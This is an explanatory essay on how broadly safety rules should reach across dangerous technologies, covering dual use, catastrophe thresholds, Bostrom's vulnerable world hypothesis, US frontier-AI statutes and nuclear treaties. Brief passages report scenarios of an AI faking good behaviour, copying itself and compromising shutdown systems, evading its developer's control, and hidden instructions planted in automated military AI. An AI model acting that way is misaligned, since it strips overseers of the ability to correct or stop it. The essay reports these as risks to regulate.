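# Which Powerful Technologies Should Be Subject to Safety Rules

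## What does it mean for safety rules to reach broadly or narrowly?

Safety rules for powerful technologies are the laws, treaties and standards that governments use to keep a technology from harming people on a very large scale. The best-known rules cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Others cover civilian reactors, laboratories and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments mostly wrote these rules one technology at a time, and people who study them disagree about whether that is good enough. Some want safety rules for every technology that could cause a catastrophe, including ones nobody has invented yet. Others want rules for only a short list of technologies, because they expect broad rules to be vague or to burden much harmless work.

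A nuclear reactor, a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens and the training of a large AI model can each endanger people far from the site, yet the rules on them have little in common. A reactor operator normally needs a licence from a national regulator, and the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear safety across borders. Pathogen laboratories have leaked. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) cites several SARS infections from laboratories in 2003 and an apparent release of foot-and-mouth disease from a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007. The World Health Organization publishes safety manuals for such laboratories, but *Dual-Use Threats* (Harris), a survey of how governments control biological technology, lists them as non-binding. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) found no international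 law that directly governed the development of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can. That mapping dates from 2019, and some governments have legislated since, so a developer's obligations now depend a good deal on where it operates.

These differences don't obviously track the danger. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) puts AI beside nuclear technology for the scale and irreversibility of what could go wrong, and sees the main difference in how fast each spreads. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants. An AI model spreads cheaply once someone releases its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. (The comparison is partly a forecast, since the nuclear half of it has a historical record and much of the AI half does not.)

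### Technology and scope

In *Structuring Techlaw*, a law-review article on how law and technology shape each other, Crootof and Ard (2021) define technology as any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends what people can do. They exclude legal, social and economic systems. Under this definition, a method for editing genes and the procedure for making a nerve agent are both technologies, even though neither is a physical object. The definition excludes the rules of a stock exchange, even if a crash ruins millions of people. It also excludes asteroids and super-volcanoes, though Rhodes and Kemp list both among the hazards that could cause a global catastrophe.

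Climate change is hard to classify as a technology risk. Machines emit greenhouse gases, but *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance* (Baum, 2013) separates climate change from the risks of emerging technologies because people everywhere drive it through ordinary actions, whereas a fairly small number of researchers and developers drive the others. Solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a technology by any definition.

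The definition also covers bicycles. It sets out which technologies to consider, but doesn't determine which of them are dangerous enough to need special rules.

In law, a rule's scope is the set of things, people, places and times it applies to. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* divides scope into four dimensions. Material scope is what the rule covers. A laboratory rule might cover a list of named viruses, or any organism that someone has made more contagious. Personal scope is who must follow the rule. The same laboratory rule might bind universities and companies but miss the amateurs who, as Harris observes, now do biology without the backing of an institution. Territorial scope is where the rule applies. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act extended to firms outside the Union if people inside it used their systems' output. Temporal scope is when the rule applies,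 including its starting date and any sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Arguments about breadth are mostly about material scope, but rules with a broad material scope can still fail if they are narrow in another way, such as in which countries they bind. Baum and Wilson recall the physicist Richard Seed, who threatened to clone a human in Japan or Mexico if the United States outlawed the technique. Even an American ban on every method of cloning might not have stopped him. Baum and Wilson conclude that a treaty on bioengineering should bind every country, because a pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone, but they concede that getting every country to join is extremely difficult.

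Breadth is also different from strictness and precision. Crootof and Ard give two examples from American local law. One is a town's leaf-blower ordinance, which covers a single kind of machine but is vague about what users should do: exercise courtesy and take reasonable steps to limit the nuisance. The other is a noise ordinance that forbids anything louder than 50 decibels between ten at night and seven in the morning, which is exact and covers every machine. So someone who favours broad safety rules need not favour vague ones, although exactness is harder to achieve when, as with "dangerous enough", no instrument measures the thing in question.

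### Dual use, catastrophe and extinction

Nearly all the technologies in this debate are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both good and harm. The term also has a narrower legal sense. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, an official summary of the EU's export regulation, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. The narrower sense suits export officials, who worry about foreign armies. It is poorly suited to accidents such as a virus escaping from a vaccine laboratory, which can kill people even though nobody involved had a military purpose.

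Beneficial and harmful uses can be hard to separate in biology. Harris describes Australian researchers who were looking for a contraceptive to control mice and unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. Their 2001 paper incidentally showed how someone might construct a new, highly virulent pathogen. Baum and Wilson discuss scientists who engineered an airborne form of the H5N1 bird flu virus, whose natural form had killed about 60 percent of people with reported infections. The scientists argued that the work would help the world prepare for a similar strain that might arise by natural mutation. If they were right, the experiment reduced the pandemic risk from natural strains but increased the risk from engineered ones.

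Flat bans on dual-use technologies are often unattractive because banning a technique that can produce both vaccines and weapons blocks both. Dual use is much less helpful for deciding which technologies need rules. Helbing and Ienca (2024), in *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation*, remark that the dual-use problem is inherent in any technology. This seems correct, so dual use can't distinguish the few dangerous technologies from the rest. To identify those, one has to look at the size of the possible harm.

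Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but "catastrophic" refers only to the harm, so an unlikely event can still be a catastrophic risk. Scholars disagree widely on how large the harm must be. Rhodes and Kemp set the threshold at the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population, or over 800 million deaths today. Baum and Wilson report one definition that requires the death of more than a quarter of the world's population, and another, from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, that puts the threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or between ten billion and ten trillion dollars in damage.

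A safety rule that applied only to technologies capable of killing a tenth of humanity might exempt one that could repeat the worst pandemic of the twentieth century. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed about 50 million people, by the figure Baum and Wilson use. That exceeds the Bostrom and Ćirković threshold wherever in their range it is set, but it was under 3 percent of the world's population, then about 1.8 billion. Lawmakers can set a threshold lower than a tenth.

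Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a quarter of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow could be one even if it killed comparatively few people. Baum and Wilson argue that preventing these permanent losses should come before everything else, because they would harm all later generations as well as the present one. Their argument depends on giving future people substantial weight. Some safety rules on very dangerous technologies can be justified without that assumption, because almost any view would treat a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of living people as bad enough to warrant them.

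### Research, possession, use and outcomes

Two rules can cover the same technology but apply at different stages. For a dangerous virus, lawmakers could regulate research by requiring a review before anyone tries to make the virus more contagious. They could regulate possession by licensing those who keep samples. They could forbid certain uses, such as releasing it as a weapon. Or they could penalize the outcome by making whoever causes an epidemic liable for it, whatever they were doing at the time.

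The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but not developing or keeping them. The Biological Weapons Convention, concluded in 1972, outlawed both. Possession is hard to regulate in biology because organisms reproduce. Harris points out that counting the quantity in store achieves little when a small seed stock can later grow into a large one. Such counting makes far more sense for uranium, which does not reproduce.

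Research rules act earliest, but they burden the most people who would never have done any harm. They also rely on someone foreseeing the danger, which the mousepox researchers did not. Outcome rules burden only those who cause damage, and the threat of having to pay for it is often enough to deter ordinary accidents. That threat is probably too weak for catastrophes, because no laboratory could compensate the victims of a global pandemic, and some catastrophes might leave nobody alive to collect. Proposals about catastrophic technologies therefore concentrate on the earlier stages.

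A rule about outcomes can easily be broad, because it need not mention any technology. Rules about research tend to focus on particular fields, because reviewers have to know what to look for. A general rule is therefore hardest to write for the research stage, where control would help most against a catastrophe.

### Three degrees of breadth

Crootof and Ard illustrate breadth with four possible rules for a park. The narrowest forbids using an AK-47 there, the next forbids guns, the next weapons, and the broadest any activity that might hurt others. They stress that these are points on a continuum. Lawyers call rules near the narrow end technology-specific, because they apply when someone uses a named technology. Lawyers call rules near the broad end technology-neutral, because they apply to a harm or an activity whatever the means.

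The debate about powerful technologies concerns three positions on or near this continuum. The narrowest is a rule for one technology, such as a statute on nuclear reactors. The middle position is a list of named technologies with a procedure for adding to it. The broadest is a general rule for anything that meets some test of danger.

Suppose somebody invents a cheap machine next year that assembles toxic compounds to order, and no list entry or statute describes it. Under the first arrangement, no rule covers the machine until a legislature passes a new law. Under the second, whoever controls the list can add the machine without a new law. Under the third, the rule applies from the day the machine works, provided it meets the test.

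The middle arrangement depends on its procedure for adding technologies. States can extend the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by protocol, as they did for blinding lasers, but when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the treaty, talks on adding lethal autonomous weapons had produced nothing because the great powers lacked interest. The general rule doesn't need to be extended in this way, but somebody must decide what counts as dangerous enough. Crootof and Ard note that lawmakers make this sort of decision under specific rules, while technology-neutral rules leave more of it to regulators, judges and the regulated firms. Specific rules are also clearer, which matters a lot when the penalty is prison.

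Actual rules often mix the three. The Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls, keeps lists of pathogens and equipment and adds a catch-all for unlisted items that a member has reason to think will be used for biological weapons.

### How many technologies, and how many regimes?

If too few technologies have safety rules, that is a reason to cover more of them, but not a reason to give them all the same rules or the same institution. Baum moves from one to the other within a few lines: he says that existing programmes cover only a handful of emerging technologies, and that a single regime would cover them all. But governments could cover more technologies by writing ten more separate treaties. The case for a single regime needs further premises, for instance that one forecasting office or one whistleblowing policy could serve every field more cheaply than ten.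 Baum later offers premises of this kind, but they need their own defence because the gap in coverage doesn't support them.

One question is how many technologies need safety rules. Another is whether those technologies should share an integrated regime, meaning one set of rules and institutions that covers several of them. A person can consistently answer "many" to the first and "no" to the second.

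Safety rules can become broader even as they are split across separate treaties, as happened with chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol covered both, but states later negotiated a separate convention for each, and these prohibited far more than the Protocol had. A drawback of the split is uneven oversight. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the chemical convention has an organisation of around 500 staff and an inspection system, while the biological convention has a three-person support unit and no means of verification. Nobody knows whether a joint treaty would have given biology real inspections or left chemistry without them.

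The second question itself has two parts, because technologies can share an institution without sharing rules. Crootof and Ard observe that motorcycles, cars and tractors pose different safety problems, and that regulators will generally do better with separate rules for each class than with one rule for all motor vehicles. A single agency could still write all three sets of rules. The institutional question also arises for a single technology. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) cautiously conclude that a well-designed central body for AI could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance scattered.

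Helbing and Ienca argue that AI, gene editing, nanotechnology and neurotechnology are merging, and that this has already made rules written field by field ineffective. If so, regulating many technologies under separate regimes may be coherent in principle but fail in practice. Their examples come largely from medicine and surveillance, such as digital pills and brain implants, and they acknowledge that many of the uses they describe are still in development. Their claim that separate rules have already failed therefore looks too strong for catastrophic technologies in general. But the underlying worry is reasonable. An AI system that helps design a pathogen could fall under both an AI law and a biosafety law, or escape oversight if each authority assumes that the other is watching. One remedy is to merge the authorities. *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science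 and Technology, proposes another, an "issue manager" to coordinate the responses to emerging technologies.

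## What makes a technology powerful enough to need special rules?

A rule for every technology that is "dangerous enough" needs a test of danger. The oldest official test dates from 1948, when the United Nations' Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to identify which weapons were outside its remit. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) quotes the definition, which covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons named.

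The open-ended clause can cover weapons that nobody had imagined in 1948. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on very rapid technological progress, describes swarms of armed drones, each the size of a large beetle. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fill about 160,000 cubic metres, less than the inside of one large aircraft hangar. Such a swarm would presumably meet the 1948 definition as written. People could still argue about whether the weapon was the swarm or the single drone, which on its own is no worse than a grenade.

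"Comparable" is also unclear because the named weapons differ so much in how many people they kill. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people in a day, while the nerve agent that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen. A future weapon need only match one of the named kinds, so the bar could be very high or quite low depending on which one a government picks. TIME's *Armaments* reported that Franklin A. Lindsay, an American adviser, offered the commission a definition without a list. He would have included any invention that could kill people and wreck property as widely as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. This definition is broader but no more exact, since such disasters range from floods that kill ten people to plagues that kill millions.

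For safety rules, the more serious limit of the 1948 wording is that it covers only weapons. Like the military sense of "dual-use", it leaves out accidents. If a company trains an AI model to write software and then loses control of the model, the company has not used a weapon. Lindsay's phrase "instrument or invention" could have covered the model.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to wise policy.

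His main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, but physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but fragments of glass would remain for decades. Before long, people with a grudge or a ransom demand would be destroying cities.

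The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
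- The world has limited capacity for global governance, meaning no dependable way to solve coordination problems when states think their vital security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Neither world war killed close to that share of people. The Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's population by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, is one of the few recorded events that might have.

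Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) questions whether technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way. One reason for doubt is that technologies can change how dangerous other technologies are. A good vaccine platform makes some future pathogens less dangerous, so a technology that would have been catastrophic in 1900 might be only moderately harmful by the time somebody invents it.

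Limiting safety rules to what Bostrom calls "black balls", technologies that make devastation "extremely likely", would be far too narrow. It would leave out actual nuclear weapons, which Bostrom classes as a grey ball because they turned out to be so hard to make, even though hardly anyone thinks they should go without rules. It would also leave out a technology with a 5 percent chance of killing a billion people.

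Bostrom's high bar makes sense because he was looking for harms bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes, such as constant surveillance or something close to a world government. Requiring laboratories to report accidents is a much smaller imposition, so a much smaller danger could justify it.

### Whose actions cause the disaster

Bostrom's typology is the more useful part of the paper for deciding which technologies the rules should cover. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability by how the disaster would come about.

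**Easy nukes (Type 1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that it takes only the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

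**Safe first strike (Type 2a).** Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect some of their nuclear forces to survive an attack and strike back, in large part because missile submarines are very hard to find. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes those submarines easy to track. Together with a few other changes, such as missile launches being hard to detect, this could have made each side fear that the other would strike first and tempted it to strike first itself, even if neither was mad or unusually aggressive.

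**Worse global warming (Type 2b).** A great many people each do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up. In Bostrom's example the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so that emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a stranger case. If fusion plants ever produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25 degrees. (This is a long way off: humanity now produces about a hundredth of one percent of that solar energy.)

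In a **"surprising strangelets" (Type 0)** case, a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they think it is safe. An example would be a physics experiment that sets off a chain reaction, turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroying the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but analyses can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because an isotope of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute to the yield did.

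These differences affect whom a rule has to bind. Suppose one person in a million would use a doomsday device if they had one. If everyone on Earth could build it, there would be about 8,000 attackers, but if only nine actors could, there would probably be none. Rules against the easy-nukes danger therefore have to reach nearly everyone with access, including amateurs and equipment suppliers. The danger of a first strike calls for agreements between states, because the dangerous actors are governments. Licensing laboratory staff would achieve very little, and a national safety law would depend on the government whose incentives are the problem.

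No single driver or factory warms the planet enough to cause a catastrophe, so a rule that applied only to people capable of causing one would exempt them all. To limit global warming, lawmakers have to regulate ordinary products and fuels, even though this will burden millions of people who mean no harm.

Technologies whose danger stays hidden until it is too late, which Bostrom calls "surprising strangelets," are the hardest to list in advance. His best clue is that accidental devastation is more plausible when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions. A rule could require a safety review for any technology that does either. It would have covered the first nuclear test, before which scientists did check whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and it would exempt most ordinary engineering.

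The typology also shows a weakness in any test applied to a device by itself. A submarine tracker destroys nothing, but it could make a nuclear war more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a state with a truly effective missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, and that its rivals might feel pressed to strike before the shield was ready. Neither device comes close to meeting the 1948 definition.

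### A thousandth of the future

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important developments ahead "grand challenges", and they define the term with unusual precision. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about handling it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. The yardstick is the gap between two extremes. At the bottom is immediate, painless human extinction. At the top is a civilization in which everybody is perfectly morally motivated and works together to produce the best outcome. In symbols, a development qualifies if

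EV(handled one way) − EV(handled another way) ≥ 0.001 × (V(best) − V(extinction)),

where V is the value of an outcome and EV is expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The probabilities are those an idealised observer would assign at the time. The values are the correct ones or, if there are no correct ones, those that people would prefer on reflection.

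The definition is wider than that of an existential risk. It would include a technology that let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 percent of all resources, which would be very bad but would leave most of humanity's prospects intact. It would also include one that led to a stable world dictatorship, even if people had a small chance of overthrowing it. The same formula works for someone who values only the next few decades.

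No regulator could measure this quantity, because the idealised observer does not exist and actual experts disagree by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. In a survey of AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, just over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from uncontrolled AI at 10 percent or more, and the rest put it lower.

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, the answer would still depend on ethics. Suppose two people agree on all the facts about a technology and a safety measure whose only effect is to lower the chance of extinction. One expects a surviving civilization to achieve 20 percent of the best possible value, and would count the measure as reaching the threshold if it cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, because 0.2 × 0.005 is 0.001. The other expects survivors to achieve only 1 percent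 of that value, and would require a cut of 10 percentage points.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer their definition as a way to decide what to prepare for, not as a legal test. Lawmakers can still learn from it that a technology can be momentous for reasons other than the deaths it might cause. But a court can't hear evidence on the value of the whole future, so statutes need to rely on something people can count.

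### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Recent American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, measure catastrophic harm by casualties and financial loss. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

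The harm must also come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the things that the law names:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

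Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act, which defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that legislators then rewrote the law to bring it closer to California's. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has California's figures and the same three kinds of conduct. It adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

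Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, kept the figure of 100. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither number is obviously special.

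Bostrom's 15 percent is roughly 25 million times larger than 50 people. Much of that gap comes from the different burdens the two thresholds are meant to justify. Bostrom's would have to justify a transformation of world politics, while California's mainly justifies paperwork, such as frameworks, reports and assessments. Fifty casualties would seem a very low threshold if a state wanted to use its definition to ban a technology outright.

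The harm figure also cannot determine which technologies need special rules. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, so a rule for every technology that could kill more than 50 would cover lorries, along with ferries, dams and airliners. California's law avoids this by applying only to frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, with extra duties for developers with large revenues. Legislators chose the technology first and used the harm figure to sort its risks.

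The single-incident requirement excludes harm that accumulates across many small incidents. If a model contributed a little to each of a million small frauds, the losses could pass $1 billion without any one incident coming close to that amount. Excluding such losses may be sensible in a law about catastrophes, since consumer and criminal law already deal with fraud. But in a general rule for powerful technologies, the same requirement would exclude every danger of the worse-global-warming type.

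### Power over people

These figures all measure deaths, injuries or property damage. A technology can also be powerful by giving some people power over others. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI could do this, and the clearest concerns armies. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines that obey one person did those jobs, that check would disappear.

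They also describe how AI could enable a coup. Someone might plant hidden instructions in an automated army's software or seize control of the army through a cyberattack. The plotters might be a foreign enemy, staff at the company that built the system, or leaders already in office. A company with the most advanced technology might even build a new military force. Surveillance could then help keep the winners in power, since AI can search vast amounts of data for dissenters. A regime could also store a perfectly loyal model and replace its AI officials with fresh copies indefinitely.

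The case for counting power is that casualty figures can miss the worst outcome. A quick coup by an automated army might kill fewer than 50 people and damage very little property, so it could fall outside California's definition of a catastrophe even if the new regime lasted for centuries. Democracies recover from many disasters, but a regime whose police never tire or defect might be very hard to remove. Some politicians have already included this idea in a legal proposal. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on "superintelligence". Their summary defined this partly as AI capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

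One objection to regulating a technology because it gives somebody too much power is that this turns safety law into constitutional law. Constitutions determine who commands the army, what the police may search and how long a leader may stay in office, through elections, courts and legislatures. A safety agency has no mandate to decide these questions. It also usually belongs to the executive, which is one of the institutions most likely to abuse an automated army. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal AI bills that would all let the government block dangerous models. If "dangerous" included "gives somebody too much power", an administration could use that authority against a firm whose models helped its opponents.

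A definition covering any technology that "gives somebody power" would also be too broad, because telephones, tax databases and ordinary rifles all give governments power over citizens. Sanders and Casar's wording is narrower, but "undermining" a government is still vague, and an official might apply it to tools that merely helped people organise protests.

California and New York avoided these questions. Both states' laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, which makes sense because states have no authority over the national army. It also means that if a president used AI to consolidate power without breaking the law, neither statute would treat the risk as catastrophic, however many people it harmed.

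The objection seems strong against asking a safety agency to judge how much power is too much, but it is weaker against rules about the machines themselves. An inspector can check whether a military AI system contains a hidden instruction, whether one person can change its orders alone, and whether it keeps records that a court could later read. These checks don't require a view on who ought to govern. Constitutions also bind governments much more than they bind private firms, so a company that could build its own automated force might fall outside both bodies of law. This is a good reason to treat power over people as grounds for regulating a technology, provided that the rules concern the technology's design and leave the distribution of political authority to the constitution.

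Considering power as well as casualties makes some choices harder, because a technology that could prevent mass deaths may also help someone to take or keep power. Surveillance is one example. Bostrom's remedies for easy mass destruction include much heavier policing, which would need surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a dictator to want such surveillance too, though they acknowledge that it could also help to catch bioterrorists or people planning a coup.

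### Five technologies compared

The tests so far point to several properties that make a technology dangerous. The table below scores five technologies on each property from 0 to 2, with 2 the most worrying. Scale measures the worst plausible single event, from dozens of deaths or fewer in a typical bad case (0) to hundreds of millions (2). Irreversibility is how hard it would be to halt or undo the damage. The third column scores how many people could cause the harm, where 0 means a handful of states, 1 means companies, many states or small expert groups, and 2 means almost anyone. Speed is how far the harm could outpace a response. A 2 for lack of defences means that no good defence exists. The scores are rough judgments, and a reasonable person could change many of them by a point.

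| | Scale | Irreversibility | People able to cause it | Speed | Lack of defences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Solar geoengineering | 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5–6 |
| Frontier AI | 1–2 | 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 6–8 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Nuclear weapons score highest on scale, speed and difficulty of defense, because a war could destroy many cities within hours and Bostrom suspects that no protective technology against them may be possible. They get a 0 for the number of people involved because only nine states have them, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. They get a 1 for irreversibility because bombs do not reproduce and survivors can rebuild. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if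 arsenals grew by orders of magnitude.

An engineered pathogen could keep spreading by itself long after its makers had lost control of it, so it scores 2 for irreversibility. Defences exist but are partial. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stockpiles of protective equipment, far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and systems to track new pathogens. They expect gene synthesis to get cheaper and the expertise needed to fall. If they are right, the score in the third column would rise from 1 to 2.

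Solar geoengineering scores in the middle on almost every criterion. Reflective particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so a government that disliked the results could stop. But if a large programme had been masking a lot of warming and then ended suddenly, temperatures would climb quickly. Its score for scale is uncertain because its worst effects, such as failed rains across a continent, are uncertain. Many states could probably afford to try it, but other countries would notice and could put pressure on them.

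The ranges for frontier AI reflect disagreement about forecasts. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future system with the wrong goals could fake good behaviour, copy itself widely and compromise the systems meant to shut it down, which would make the harm fast and nearly irreversible. Someone who finds this implausible would lower the scores for scale and speed, but perhaps not for irreversibility, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread.

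Cars kill over a million people a year, more than nuclear weapons have killed in their entire history. Yet cars pass only one of the five tests, the number of people able to cause harm, since almost any adult can kill somebody with a car. The deaths come a few at a time, in mostly unrelated crashes, which lets governments learn from them. After enough crashes, engineers can see which designs kill people, insurers can price the risk, courts can award damages and manufacturers can recall a faulty model.

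Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois law, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. He said government responded to each by building safeguards instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone. The comparison is a fair reason to have rules, but it is less helpful in deciding when to introduce them, because many car safeguards came after people had studied fatal crashes. If a technology's first serious accident might kill millions, or might disable the means of recalling it, the rules have to be in place beforehand. Although a large annual death toll is a good reason for ordinary safety rules, special rules are for cases where society may not get to learn by trial and error.

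The totals in the last column deserve little weight because the properties multiply each other's effects, and adding the scores understates the worst combinations. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, its score in the third column would rise from 0 to 2 and its total only from 7 to 9, but on Bostrom's account city life would end. A law that required a technology to pass every test would exempt nuclear weapons, while requiring only one would cover cars. Scale should probably come first, because hardly any of the other properties matter much when the worst event is small.

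Even the scores for cars depend on the type of harm, and these scores are based on crashes. Bostrom uses driving as an example of the small, convenient choices that together heat the planet. Measured by exhaust, the world's cars would score well above 0 for scale and irreversibility, although no individual driver could do much damage.

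## Which powerful technologies are under safety rules today?

Governments have built up rules on dangerous technologies piecemeal over about a century, usually without comparing one danger with another. Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey is probably the broadest overview of the result. It covered eight hazards: AI, asteroid impacts, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions, and risks that nobody has identified yet. For each hazard, they listed the treaties, international bodies, expert networks and campaign groups that dealt with it, then judged what these covered, what they missed and what needed attention. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, two conditions that leave societies more fragile.

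Two researchers who examined a representative sample of institutions judged that international law covered nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately, because the institutions often had no clear means of enforcement. Solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI had almost no binding rules, and no central body had the power to coordinate responses or watch for new dangers. Most of these findings still hold in late 2026. The main changes are that AI now has more rules and the largest nuclear arsenals have fewer.

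### Nuclear weapons and reactors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, although they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty.

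The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons, under a system called safeguards. Each of these states declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations using seals, cameras and samples. If a government has accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit sites that it did not declare. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone itself.

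Safeguards inspectors check whether nuclear material is being diverted to a weapons programme. National regulators handle the risk that a reactor might melt down. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, requires its members to have such a regulator and to submit reports for other members to review. It applies only to civilian power plants on land and has no penalties for breaking its rules.

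No treaty now limits the size of the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the last to do so, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles each and provided for on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for a while if the United States did too, but Washington did not accept. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* attributes the refusal to China's build-up, which it says made the United States unwilling to limit its own forces. A few Cold War agreements survive, such as a 1971 accord on preventing accidental war, but none limits the number of weapons.

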